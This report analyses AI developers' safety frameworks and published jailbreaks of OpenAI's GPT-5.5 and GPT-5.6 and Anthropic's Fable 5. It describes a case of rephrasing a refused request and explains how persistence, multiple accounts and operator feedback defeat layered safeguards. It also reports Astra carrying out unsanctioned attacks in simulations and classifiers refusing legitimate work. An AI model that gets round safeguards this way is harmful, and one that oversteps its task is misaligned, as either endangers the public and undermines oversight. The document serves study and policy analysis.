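# Published gaps in AI developers' safeguards, and what they show about voluntary safety frameworks

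## What voluntary safety frameworks promise and what a jailbreak defeats

A voluntary safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and which protections it will apply when a model has them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and at least nine other companies have written one. Much of the worry is about misuse, such as using a capable model to help build a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. Safeguards are any measures developers take against misuse, from training the model to refuse certain requests to banning the accounts of people who keep making them. A jailbreak is a way of using a model that gets past its safeguards.

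Developers look for jailbreaks in their own products and often publish what they find, so the same company may promise to guard a capability and report that testers got past its safeguards. Whether the report contradicts the promise depends on what the company promised, and companies usually don't promise that their safeguards will stop everyone.

### From a named risk to a release decision

Voluntary safety frameworks cover a short list of extreme risks. They add scrutiny on top of a company's ordinary policies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

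The developer starts by naming a risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a risk suits a framework best when the model makes the danger worse than existing tools already do, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could be instant or irreversible. The developer then works out how an attacker would get from the model to the harm, and which steps would be hard. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends concentrating safeguards on these bottlenecks. Help with a step attackers already find easy adds little risk.

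A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger protections. One threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The wording appears in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve frameworks by a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two thresholds for cyberattacks recur across companies: the model lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or it carries out whole attacks without human direction.

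Most frameworks use capability as the trigger. Developers could instead use the computing power that went into training, which is easy to measure but a loose guide to danger, or a direct estimate of risk, which would be a better guide if anyone could make one reliably. Capability falls between the two on both counts. The word "significantly" is imprecise, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgement about how much help counts.

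The developer then tests the model, often at three points: without safeguards, to measure its full capabilities; with safeguards, to measure how much they reduce those capabilities; and again close to release. The tests include question sets, hacking exercises in sealed-off environments, trials that compare people working with and without the model, and red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards. No single test is conclusive. A model's training data may include the solutions to a public exercise, and the simulated networks have no defenders. The Forum says it remains unclear which combination of results shows that a model has crossed a threshold.

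If a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, sets its cyber threshold at a model that can solve hacking challenges half the time when those challenges would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer must check the identity of anyone who wants its advanced cyber abilities, watch for criminal use, ban the people responsible, and make a "best-effort" attempt at refusals and filters. The requirements are stricter for chemical and biological weapons, where the developer must verify that thousands of hours of red-teaming cannot turn up a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that unlocks a whole class of forbidden requests.

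Because of this difference in wording, getting past best-effort filters does not show that the developer broke its word. The developer would violate the biological clause, however, if it left open a universal jailbreak that testers had found before release.

In December 2025, METR found that all twelve safety frameworks it reviewed included some protections at deployment, but only nine had capability thresholds, and only nine set conditions for halting a release.

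### Where the promises came from

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made commitments at the White House. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the text as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts; to share information about attempts to circumvent safeguards; to make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities; and to report their systems' limitations publicly. They named no thresholds and did not promise to hold back a dangerous model. The commitments also did not settle who would audit the companies or hold them accountable, as PBS reported the same day in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). Eight more companies joined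 that September.

In 2023, METR proposed thresholds with consequences, and the first developer tried out such a policy that September. The UK government took up the idea in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which described developers setting risk thresholds in advance and committing to specific protections at each.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies turned this into a joint pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Chinese and Emirati firms among them. Each company agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The strongest promise in the full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024),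 is that the signatories will not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

The same text weakens that promise by letting the company itself judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and by letting it change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge and said in the same announcement that regulation would have to accompany it.

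Four more companies signed later. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published frameworks, listed six signatories without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The word "voluntary" is no longer entirely accurate, because California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though developers still write the contents.

### What each layer of safeguards can catch

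No developer relies on one safeguard. Developers usually combine several imperfect layers, an approach called "defence in depth", so that if one layer misses something, another has a fair chance of catching it.

The innermost layer is refusal training. The developer shows the model examples of requests to decline, then rewards it for declining similar ones. This works well on plain requests, but the model remains largely able to do what it was trained to refuse. According to the Frontier Model Forum, further training on harmful material and prompts designed to override refusals can both undo refusal training.

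Classifiers are separate automated systems that check requests or answers and block the ones they judge dangerous. Checking every exchange with a large classifier takes a lot of computation, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a two-stage design for Anthropic's classifiers. The first classifier needs little computation, checks every exchange, and passes only suspicious ones to a second that needs more. The second evaluates each answer in the context of the whole conversation, because an answer can look harmless in isolation. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used a fortieth of the computation of the paper's baseline.

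Classifiers struggle to judge intent. A request to find the weak point in a piece of software reads the same whether it comes from the person who maintains the software or from a thief. People can also break a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. To compensate, Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these as a "safety margin", meant to ensure that a request the classifiers slightly misjudge is still unlikely to be dangerous. As a result, the system sometimes refuses legitimate users' ordinary work.

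Monitoring looks at behaviour over time, so it can pick out an account that asks increasingly specific questions about an attack technique, even if each question would pass on its own. But much of it happens after the model has answered, and human review is slow. Monitoring also requires the developer to read much of what people write, and researchers with honest reasons for probing a model can look a lot like attackers.

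When monitoring finds misuse, developers can ban the account, but the person behind it may open another. Developers can also limit access beforehand, by checking users' identities before offering the riskiest abilities or by releasing a model to a small vetted group first. These limits can stop an anonymous attacker whom no classifier would have recognised. They do little against forged credentials or an insider at a legitimate firm, and small organisations that can't pass the vetting lose access to useful tools.

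All of these safeguards except refusal training operate on the developer's own service, so they have no effect on someone who uses another company's model or runs one at home.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ mainly in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak uses one method to unlock a whole class of forbidden requests. Anthropic also distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only requests that are probably harmless but are blocked as a safety margin.

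Testing for universality requires deciding what "a whole class" means in practice. Perez and Sharma used eight target queries. After more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack had drawn out answers to all eight in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is a strong result about universal jailbreaks, but an attack that succeeded on only five of the eight would not have counted. The result is therefore compatible with any number of narrow jailbreaks, and it covers only the hours that the testers put in.

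Anthropic rates narrow jailbreaks as typically of low to moderate severity because their narrowness limits the attacker. This is plausible for harms that take many steps, since a person who gets help with one step still has to manage the others alone. It is less convincing when that one step is the main obstacle. Anthropic allows for this in a later post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, where it says that a single output, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, can be serious enough to require a response even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable.

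The company also says that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". If so, a developer that promised perfect safeguards in its framework could keep that promise only by releasing no models.

### Broken rules, failed safeguards and broken commitments

It is easy to run three events together here, and they have different culprits.

A user breaks a service's usage policy by asking for something the policy forbids, even if the model refuses. A safeguard fails when it lets through what its designers built it to block. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, as when a contracted tester gets past the safeguard. A developer breaks its commitment when it does not do what it said in writing it would do.

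Much rule-breaking falls outside what safety frameworks cover. For example, Anthropic places fraud and scams outside the scope of the cyber classifiers on Fable 5, so a scammer who gets help from the model has not defeated those classifiers.

Halden, a hypothetical developer, has a framework with one biological threshold. If a model crosses it, Halden promises to release the model only after 1,000 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak. It also promises to run classifiers on all traffic, and to fix any confirmed jailbreak within ten days or else restrict the model to users whose identity it has checked. Halden's new model crosses the threshold. In 1,200 hours, testers find two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one. Halden fixes the two, describes them publicly and releases the model.

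Six weeks later, a user asks for help with a forbidden procedure. The model refuses thirty-odd times, then gives a partial answer. Halden's monitoring flags the account the next morning. Halden bans the user, retrains the classifier within a week and publishes a note about it.

The user broke the usage policy with the first request. The safeguards failed on the last one. Halden kept its commitment throughout, because it never promised that no request would get through. Any of the following would change that verdict:

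- Halden stopped the red-teaming after 300 hours and released the model anyway.
- The testers did find a universal jailbreak, and Halden released the model with the hole still open.
- Halden confirmed the user's method and then, for two months, neither fixed it nor restricted access.
- Shortly before release, Halden cut the 1,000 hours to 200 and told nobody. Seoul signatories may revise their approach, but they agreed to explain revisions publicly.

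The user's conversation with the model could be identical in all of these versions, so a transcript of a successful jailbreak isn't enough to show that the developer broke a commitment. That also depends on what the developer knew, when it knew it, and what it had promised to do.

Halden is also unrealistically easy to judge, because its promises include numbers. If it had promised only "robust safeguards", the partial answer would not show whether it had kept its promise. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found their commitments generally so vague that outsiders struggle to determine whether companies have kept them. On its scale, a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would score 54%, three times the current median. A company can therefore have a clean record partly because it promised very little, and still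 have weak safeguards.

### The arithmetic of persistence

Halden's user got through by not giving up, and a little probability explains why this works so often. Suppose a safeguard blocks a certain kind of request 99% of the time, and suppose for now that each try is independent of the others. The chance that $n$ tries all fail is $0.99^n$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^n.$$

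For 100 tries this comes to $1 - 0.366$, or about 63%. If the safeguard blocks 95% of tries, 20 tries give about 64%. The two results are close because in both cases the number of tries is one divided by the success rate, which gives a result near $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%.

Better safeguards help. If a safeguard blocks 99.9% of attempts instead of 99%, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries falls to about 10%, and the number of tries needed for even odds rises from 69 to 693. A program can easily make that many attempts, though typing them by hand would take a person a long time.

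Real tries are not independent, however, so the estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose one of a hundred attack methods always works and the rest never do. A method picked at random fails 99% of the time, the same rate as before. Someone who picks one at random and repeats it a hundred times has a 1% chance of success, while someone who tries all hundred is certain to succeed. The block rate alone is not enough to distinguish these two cases. Attackers also learn from refusals, so their later tries improve, and a method that has worked once will probably work again until the developer blocks it.

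Bans change the sum in a different way, by cutting the series short. Say that every blocked try carries a 5% chance of losing the account (an invented figure). On each try the user then succeeds with probability 1%, loses the account with probability 4.95%, and otherwise tries again. The chance of succeeding before the ban arrives is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.0495} \approx 17\%,$$

however patient the user is. With no ban it would approach 100%.

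But if the user can open five accounts, one after another, the chance rises back to about 60%. A ban's value depends largely on how hard it is to get a new account, which is a good argument for pairing bans with identity checks, as METR's template does. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that people can spread their queries over several accounts so that no single account looks suspicious.

The same calculation shows why developers single out universal jailbreaks. A plan that needs eight separate forbidden answers would take our persistent user about 800 tries on average and, at the invented ban rate, use up about 40 accounts, giving the developer many chances to notice. Someone with a reliable universal jailbreak might need only eight or ten requests, and the developer may notice nothing until the model has given all the answers.

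### How a gap becomes public

Here, a published gap is a weakness in a safeguard that the developer has made public or confirmed. Many appear in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model about its abilities, risks and safeguards. The developer decides what the card includes. A company that pays for a thousand hours of red-teaming will also tend to find more weaknesses than one that pays for ten, so a long list may reflect careful testing more than a weak product.

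Outside testers find other gaps. Some, such as government institutes, work with the developer before release, while others are researchers at universities or rival companies who search independently. Anthropic, for example, confirmed a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards that researchers at Amazon had reported. Bounty programmes invite this work and often pay for it. Anthropic takes reports of cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform that passes outsiders' security findings to companies, but the public sees those reports only if someone publishes them.

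Developers also publish threat reports about real misuse they detected on their own services. These reports are the best evidence that a gap mattered outside a test, but they cover only the misuse the developer noticed and chose to describe.

Developers have the least control over disclosure through lawsuits. A complaint can put months of a user's conversations on the public record at a time the company did not choose. But the plaintiff chooses the excerpts, and the claims remain allegations until the company concedes them or a court rules on them.

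## GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6: released after testers found universal jailbreaks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its testers developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had given them, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak also worked in agentic settings, where the model uses software tools to carry out a long task, choosing each step based on the last.

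OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. AISI could not check the final version because of a configuration problem, which Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also mentions. The updates may well have worked, but AISI did not confirm this.

AISI's testers were specialists, so an ordinary user would probably need much longer than six hours. "Every query" refers to a list that OpenAI wrote, though a developer's list presumably includes the requests it most wants to block. A jailbreak also can't give a model abilities it lacks, and in the same evaluation GPT-5.5 failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

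### AISI's test rounds on GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model family, GPT-5.6, consists of the flagship, Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treats all three as "High" in both cyber capability and biological and chemical capability, one level below "Critical", the top level in its safety framework. It gave the models to a small group of partners on June 26, 2026, and made them generally available on July 9.

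OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on the day of the general release, briefly describes AISI's testing. Over several rounds, AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI changed the system in response. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Some of them kept working over long agentic tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system).

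The jailbreaks also did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, for example by disguising the request in a form the model handles poorly. However, an attacker using AISI's methods would apparently have had close to the model's full ability.

In the card, OpenAI is less definite about fixing the jailbreaks AISI found than about fixing other testers' findings. Four private red-teaming organisations started work on June 3, and OpenAI states that it mitigated all of their findings before launch. It says only that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks AISI reported. This difference in wording may be accidental, but the card includes no results from an AISI retest of the final system, and it reports that AISI expected more red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks. It also omits how many rounds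 there were and how long each jailbreak took to find.

None of this was in the safeguards section of OpenAI's earlier card for the June preview. That card included the results of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks, which were much more encouraging.

### The automated search

OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks using computing time equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years. The search used several automated methods, including reinforcement learning, in which a program tries attacks and gets rewarded for the ones that succeed.

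OpenAI tested the best attack it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. After OpenAI added protections, that figure fell to zero.

That result of zero successes applies to one attack. It shows that OpenAI can fix a vulnerability it knows about, but it is weak evidence about attacks the search never tried.

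In AISI's testing, human experts repeatedly jailbroke Sol within hours, although the automated search alone might suggest that it was extremely hard to jailbreak. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI does not give AISI's success rate on CyberGym or the exact version of the system that AISI attacked in each round. Still, the large amount of computing shows only how much effort went into the search, which evidently did not cover everything that skilled people would think of. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI gives this limitation as its reason for also using human testers.

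### OpenAI's case for releasing the model

OpenAI accepts in the system card that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and it aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" to find them. It bases its case for release on what the model can do, how many obstacles an attacker would meet, how quickly OpenAI repairs weaknesses, and how much defenders gain.

GPT-5.6 Sol can find vulnerabilities and build pieces of exploits, but in testing it did not carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets by itself. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) gives the example of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, where the model found bugs and some parts of an attack but never assembled a working one. OpenAI adds that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might combine the model with other tools.

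OpenAI next argues that causing severe harm takes many steps. It plans around three catastrophic scenarios: a break-in to industrial control systems, a flaw in widely used software that lets an attack spread by itself, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. It expects an attacker to need dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model to get useful help. OpenAI says that if every exchange needed its own narrow jailbreak, the model's performance would degrade and the attacker's costs would rise exponentially.

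Whether they really rise exponentially depends on what happens after a block. Suppose an attack needs 50 exchanges and each disguised request gets through 90% of the time (both figures are invented). If a single block ends the attempt, the chance of finishing is

$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%.$$

But if the attacker can try again, the attack takes about 56 requests on average, and that number grows only in proportion to the number of exchanges. So this step of the argument depends heavily on bans and account reviews. It also applies only to narrow jailbreaks, and AISI found universal ones that kept working throughout an agentic task.

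The third step in OpenAI's argument is that an attacker must get past several layers of safeguards. OpenAI uses refusal training, account bans and vetting for the most sensitive abilities. On all three models, a fast classifier scans conversations and passes anything related to cyber or biological risk to a slower reasoning model, which can block the answer. Sol and Terra also have new classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause an answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful. According to OpenAI, Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models.

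The scanning system caught 80.6% of the dangerous cyber examples in OpenAI's test set and 94.8% of the biological ones. OpenAI chose difficult examples, including borderline cases, so the system should do better on ordinary traffic, but attackers will look for the difficult cases.

If refusal training stopped 90% of dangerous cyber requests (again an invented figure) and the scanning system caught 80.6%, fewer than 2% would get past both, assuming the two fail independently. In biology, OpenAI tries to make them more independent by training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to miss the same things. But a universal jailbreak against the whole system beats all the layers together, and multiplying their separate failure rates is of little use in estimating how hard such a jailbreak is to find.

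OpenAI intends continuous repair to address attacks that get past its layers of safeguards. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, changes the safeguards and tests the method again. It then adds the method to its regular tests so that later changes don't make the jailbreak work again. The automated search continues after release.

The last step is the benefit to defenders. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. If so, wide access lets software maintainers repair flaws before attackers get more capable tools, though OpenAI warns that this opportunity may shrink as models improve at offence. This is probably the strongest part of the case, because it can succeed even if some attackers get through. But it depends on broad access being much more useful to defence than giving the model's cyber abilities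 to vetted defenders alone. The card doesn't estimate how much defensive work that restriction would have lost. There must be some loss, since plenty of software depends on small groups of maintainers who would never apply to a vetting programme.

OpenAI's leadership concluded from this evidence that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the standard in its Preparedness Framework. The internal report behind that decision is confidential, partly because it contains details that would help attackers. Outsiders can follow the argument but can't check how OpenAI weighed the AISI result against the other evidence.

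### Whether repairing one jailbreak makes the next harder to find

OpenAI's goal was to make universal jailbreaks hard to find. Its record of fixing them quickly doesn't establish whether it met that goal.

To see why, suppose a system has $N$ weaknesses, testers are equally likely to come across any of them, and the first takes six hours to find on average. After the developer has repaired $k$ of them, the average time to find the next is

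$$6 \times \frac{N}{N-k} \text{ hours}.$$

After the developer has repaired four weaknesses, testers will need about 30 hours to find another if the system started with five, but only about six hours and three minutes if it started with 500. In both cases, the developer can truthfully say that it fixed every reported jailbreak.

The useful evidence is therefore how much longer each search takes than the one before. If AISI had needed six hours in the first round, forty in the second and three hundred in the third, OpenAI would have a good argument that the remaining weaknesses were rare. The card doesn't report how long each round took, but it does report jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, which looks more like a system with 500 weaknesses than one with five.

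Real repairs may differ from this model in ways that could favour either side. A good repair may block a whole family of related methods at once, so the number of weaknesses could fall much faster than the number of reports suggests. Testers may also get better at attacking the system as they learn it, in which case a steady search time could conceal real progress in the safeguards. On the other hand, a repair may block only the exact method in the report and not its close variants, and AISI's expectation of "similar jailbreaks" suggests that it saw at least some of this.

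AISI has seen the time needed to find jailbreaks increase for other models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of malicious request. So developers can make models measurably harder to jailbreak. The report also states that AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

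Critics of the release decision can cite OpenAI's own system card, which reports that the testers with the best record against the system broke it every time and expected to do so again. The Decoder had already concluded from GPT-5.5 that jailbreaks remain a serious weakness even in the most capable models. A commentary on the preview card, *GPT-5.6 The System Card*, complained more broadly that OpenAI's cards omit many things that Anthropic's include. It would have been valuable for OpenAI to add how long AISI needed in each round, which it could have done without revealing anything about the methods to attackers.

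OpenAI's main reply is that AISI had help no real attacker would get. AISI's testers could read the reasoning of the model that reviews flagged conversations and the exact wording of the policy it applies, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. That feedback lets a tester change one thing at a time and see the effect. An outsider who gets blocked has to guess which layer did it and why.

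This is a good reply, and it probably means that "within hours" understates the time an outsider would need. We don't know by how much, because the card reports no trial in which the same experts worked without the extra access. Outsiders also have some advantages, since there are far more of them, they have months, and they can share any method that one of them finds. But a real attacker risks being banned partway through, and the card does not describe bans as part of AISI's tests. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found no universal jailbreak in Sol.

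The published evidence shows that OpenAI acts on reports of jailbreaks, but not that a skilled team would struggle to find the next universal jailbreak. OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-5.6 therefore has to rest mainly on the model's limited ability to carry out attacks and on the benefit to defenders, both of which can change with the next model.

### GPT-6 Astra and restricted access

The models changed within two months. OpenAI first updated GPT-5.6 on August 6, when it put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT, with an upgrade for free users too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that update, describes the same safeguards as in July and lists no new outside test of them.

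Then, on September 1, OpenAI announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability, the first of its models to do so. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step. In OpenAI's tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. Sol had not managed a complete attack of this kind, but Astra had, so OpenAI could no longer rely on its model being unable to carry one out.

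OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections. OpenAI focused much of this work on the model's own refusals. The results below come from running a fixed set of jailbreak prompts against each model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards it normally has.

| Share of jailbreak prompts refused | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
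|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |

The gap between the generations is very large, partly because programs wrote the test prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. Those models were bound to do badly, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise the attacks it trained on, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking program that it had kept out of training. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt over several turns. About one cyber prompt in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, and in normal use the outer safeguards would have to catch those.

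In OpenAI's tests of the full system, old cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits, and neither did systematic variations on them. But a search for new methods found some that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. One measured part of the search took about 200,000 GPU-hours. That figure counts only the computing used by Astra, not by the attacking programs, so it can't be used to tell whether OpenAI searched more or less than it did for GPT-5.6.

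Four experienced private red-teaming organisations also attacked the system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. A method had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model able to do the forbidden work well. This is a reasonable definition of a dangerous jailbreak, and the result is good news for OpenAI. It isn't quite comparable with the GPT-5.6 results, though. In those tests, the first threshold was forbidden output on several examples, and testers could read the reviewing model's reasoning. The Astra card mentions feedback on which stage blocked a request, but not access to a reviewing model's reasoning.

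AISI had broken both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so another set of AISI rounds would be the most informative comparison, but the card's section on safeguards reports none. AISI did publish a result on September 28 about Astra's own conduct. It found that in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI claims, and its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* repeats, that Astra is much more robust to jailbreaks than Sol. The evidence supports this claim for the attacks that OpenAI and its contractors tried, but it is unknown whether AISI would now need days or weeks instead of hours to jailbreak the model.

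SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested whether the safeguarded system refused harmful biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for Sol.

OpenAI released Astra broadly but restricted its most advanced cyber abilities, citing the model's capability. At first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber work, with wider access for vetted defenders planned through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Under the default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that involved writing demonstration exploits, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue access. An attacker who takes over a vetted defender's account would therefore have little need for a jailbreak, and OpenAI lists stolen trusted identities among the threats it plans for.

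In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group for a different reason: the US government had asked it to. OpenAI objected at the time to making such requests a long-term default, and it lifted the limit after thirteen days. OpenAI did not publicly give an outside tester's jailbreak as the reason for restricting access in either case.

OpenAI did change how its threat model treats narrow jailbreaks. For GPT-5.6, the company was "comparatively less concerned" with methods that work on a single task. For Astra, it still gives priority to reusable attacks, but it now also tracks single-task failures that enable an important step towards severe harm. It also names attackers who spread harmless-looking steps over several sessions or accounts. This makes sense for a more capable model because, when the model can do most of an attack by itself, one successful request may help an attacker as much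 as fifty did before.

Later in September, OpenAI added two products to the same card. One is dots, a set of always-on agents that run on Astra and can act through a user's email and other accounts. Human testers spent most of their time on a different danger, malicious instructions hidden in the messages an agent reads. In OpenAI's tests, the agents' misuse safeguards blocked 87.5% of high-risk cyber activity, compared with 85% for those on its coding product.

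The other addition was a pair of cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI rates High in cyber capability, below Critical. OpenAI gave them the safeguards described in the GPT-5.6 card, which AISI had bypassed in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched. The new models refuse more jailbreak prompts than their predecessor did, and the safeguards presumably include the fixes made after AISI's reports. OpenAI reports no new outside attempt to jailbreak either model.

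## Claude Fable 5: a narrow jailbreak, a government shutdown and a severity scale

AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI still released the model to the public. A much smaller finding led the US government to restrict who could use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The restriction took the model offline worldwide in June 2026, three days after its launch. Officials thought the finding was serious, Anthropic thought it was minor, and the industry had no agreed way to settle the matter. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have since each proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks. The Fable 5 finding would probably get the lowest grade on either scale.

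### From launch to shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Mythos 5, the less guarded version, went to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards meant to block access to the model's most dangerous hacking abilities. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

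Anthropic says it warned at launch that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find, and to detect and shut down attacks that got through. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, AISI, private companies and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before launch, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also began keeping Fable users' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, even though this was unpopular with customers.

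Researchers at Amazon, which offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive covering both models. It required Anthropic to get an individual licence before supplying either model to any destination abroad or to a foreign person anywhere. The blogger thezvi quotes the text, which Bloomberg obtained, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

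US export rules can treat giving a foreign national access inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign-national employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and it switched both models off for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

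### What the Amazon researchers found

The most detailed public description of the experiment comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and said she appeared to be the only outside expert to have read the paper. In her account, which thezvi reproduces, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and a less capable Anthropic model, Opus, to review the code for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when the researchers asked for closely related work in a different way. They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs.

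Anthropic confirmed on June 30 that Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and had written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's June 12 statement had not mentioned the exploit code. The code is consistent with Moussouris's description, since a script that tests a fix often has to trigger the flaw.

Anthropic also ran the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

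The comparison is convincing for these particular flaws but is weaker evidence about the technique. An exercise that Haiku can do is too easy to show what Fable 5 would do with a flaw that only Mythos can find.

Commentators also disagreed about whether this was a jailbreak. Thezvi says it wasn't, because repairing insecure code is what a coding model is for. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that the restriction on creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Thezvi is probably right that the result was mild, but it probably was a jailbreak on the usual definition, because Fable 5 had refused a request and then did much the same work. Anthropic itself calls the method a bypass.

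### Why Anthropic blocks harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic's explanation for the mildness rests on how it sets its classifiers. In a post on July 2, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four categories:

- Prohibited use, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant.
- High-risk dual use, which includes penetration testing, writing exploits, and finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find.
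- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find.
- Benign use, such as debugging and installing patches.

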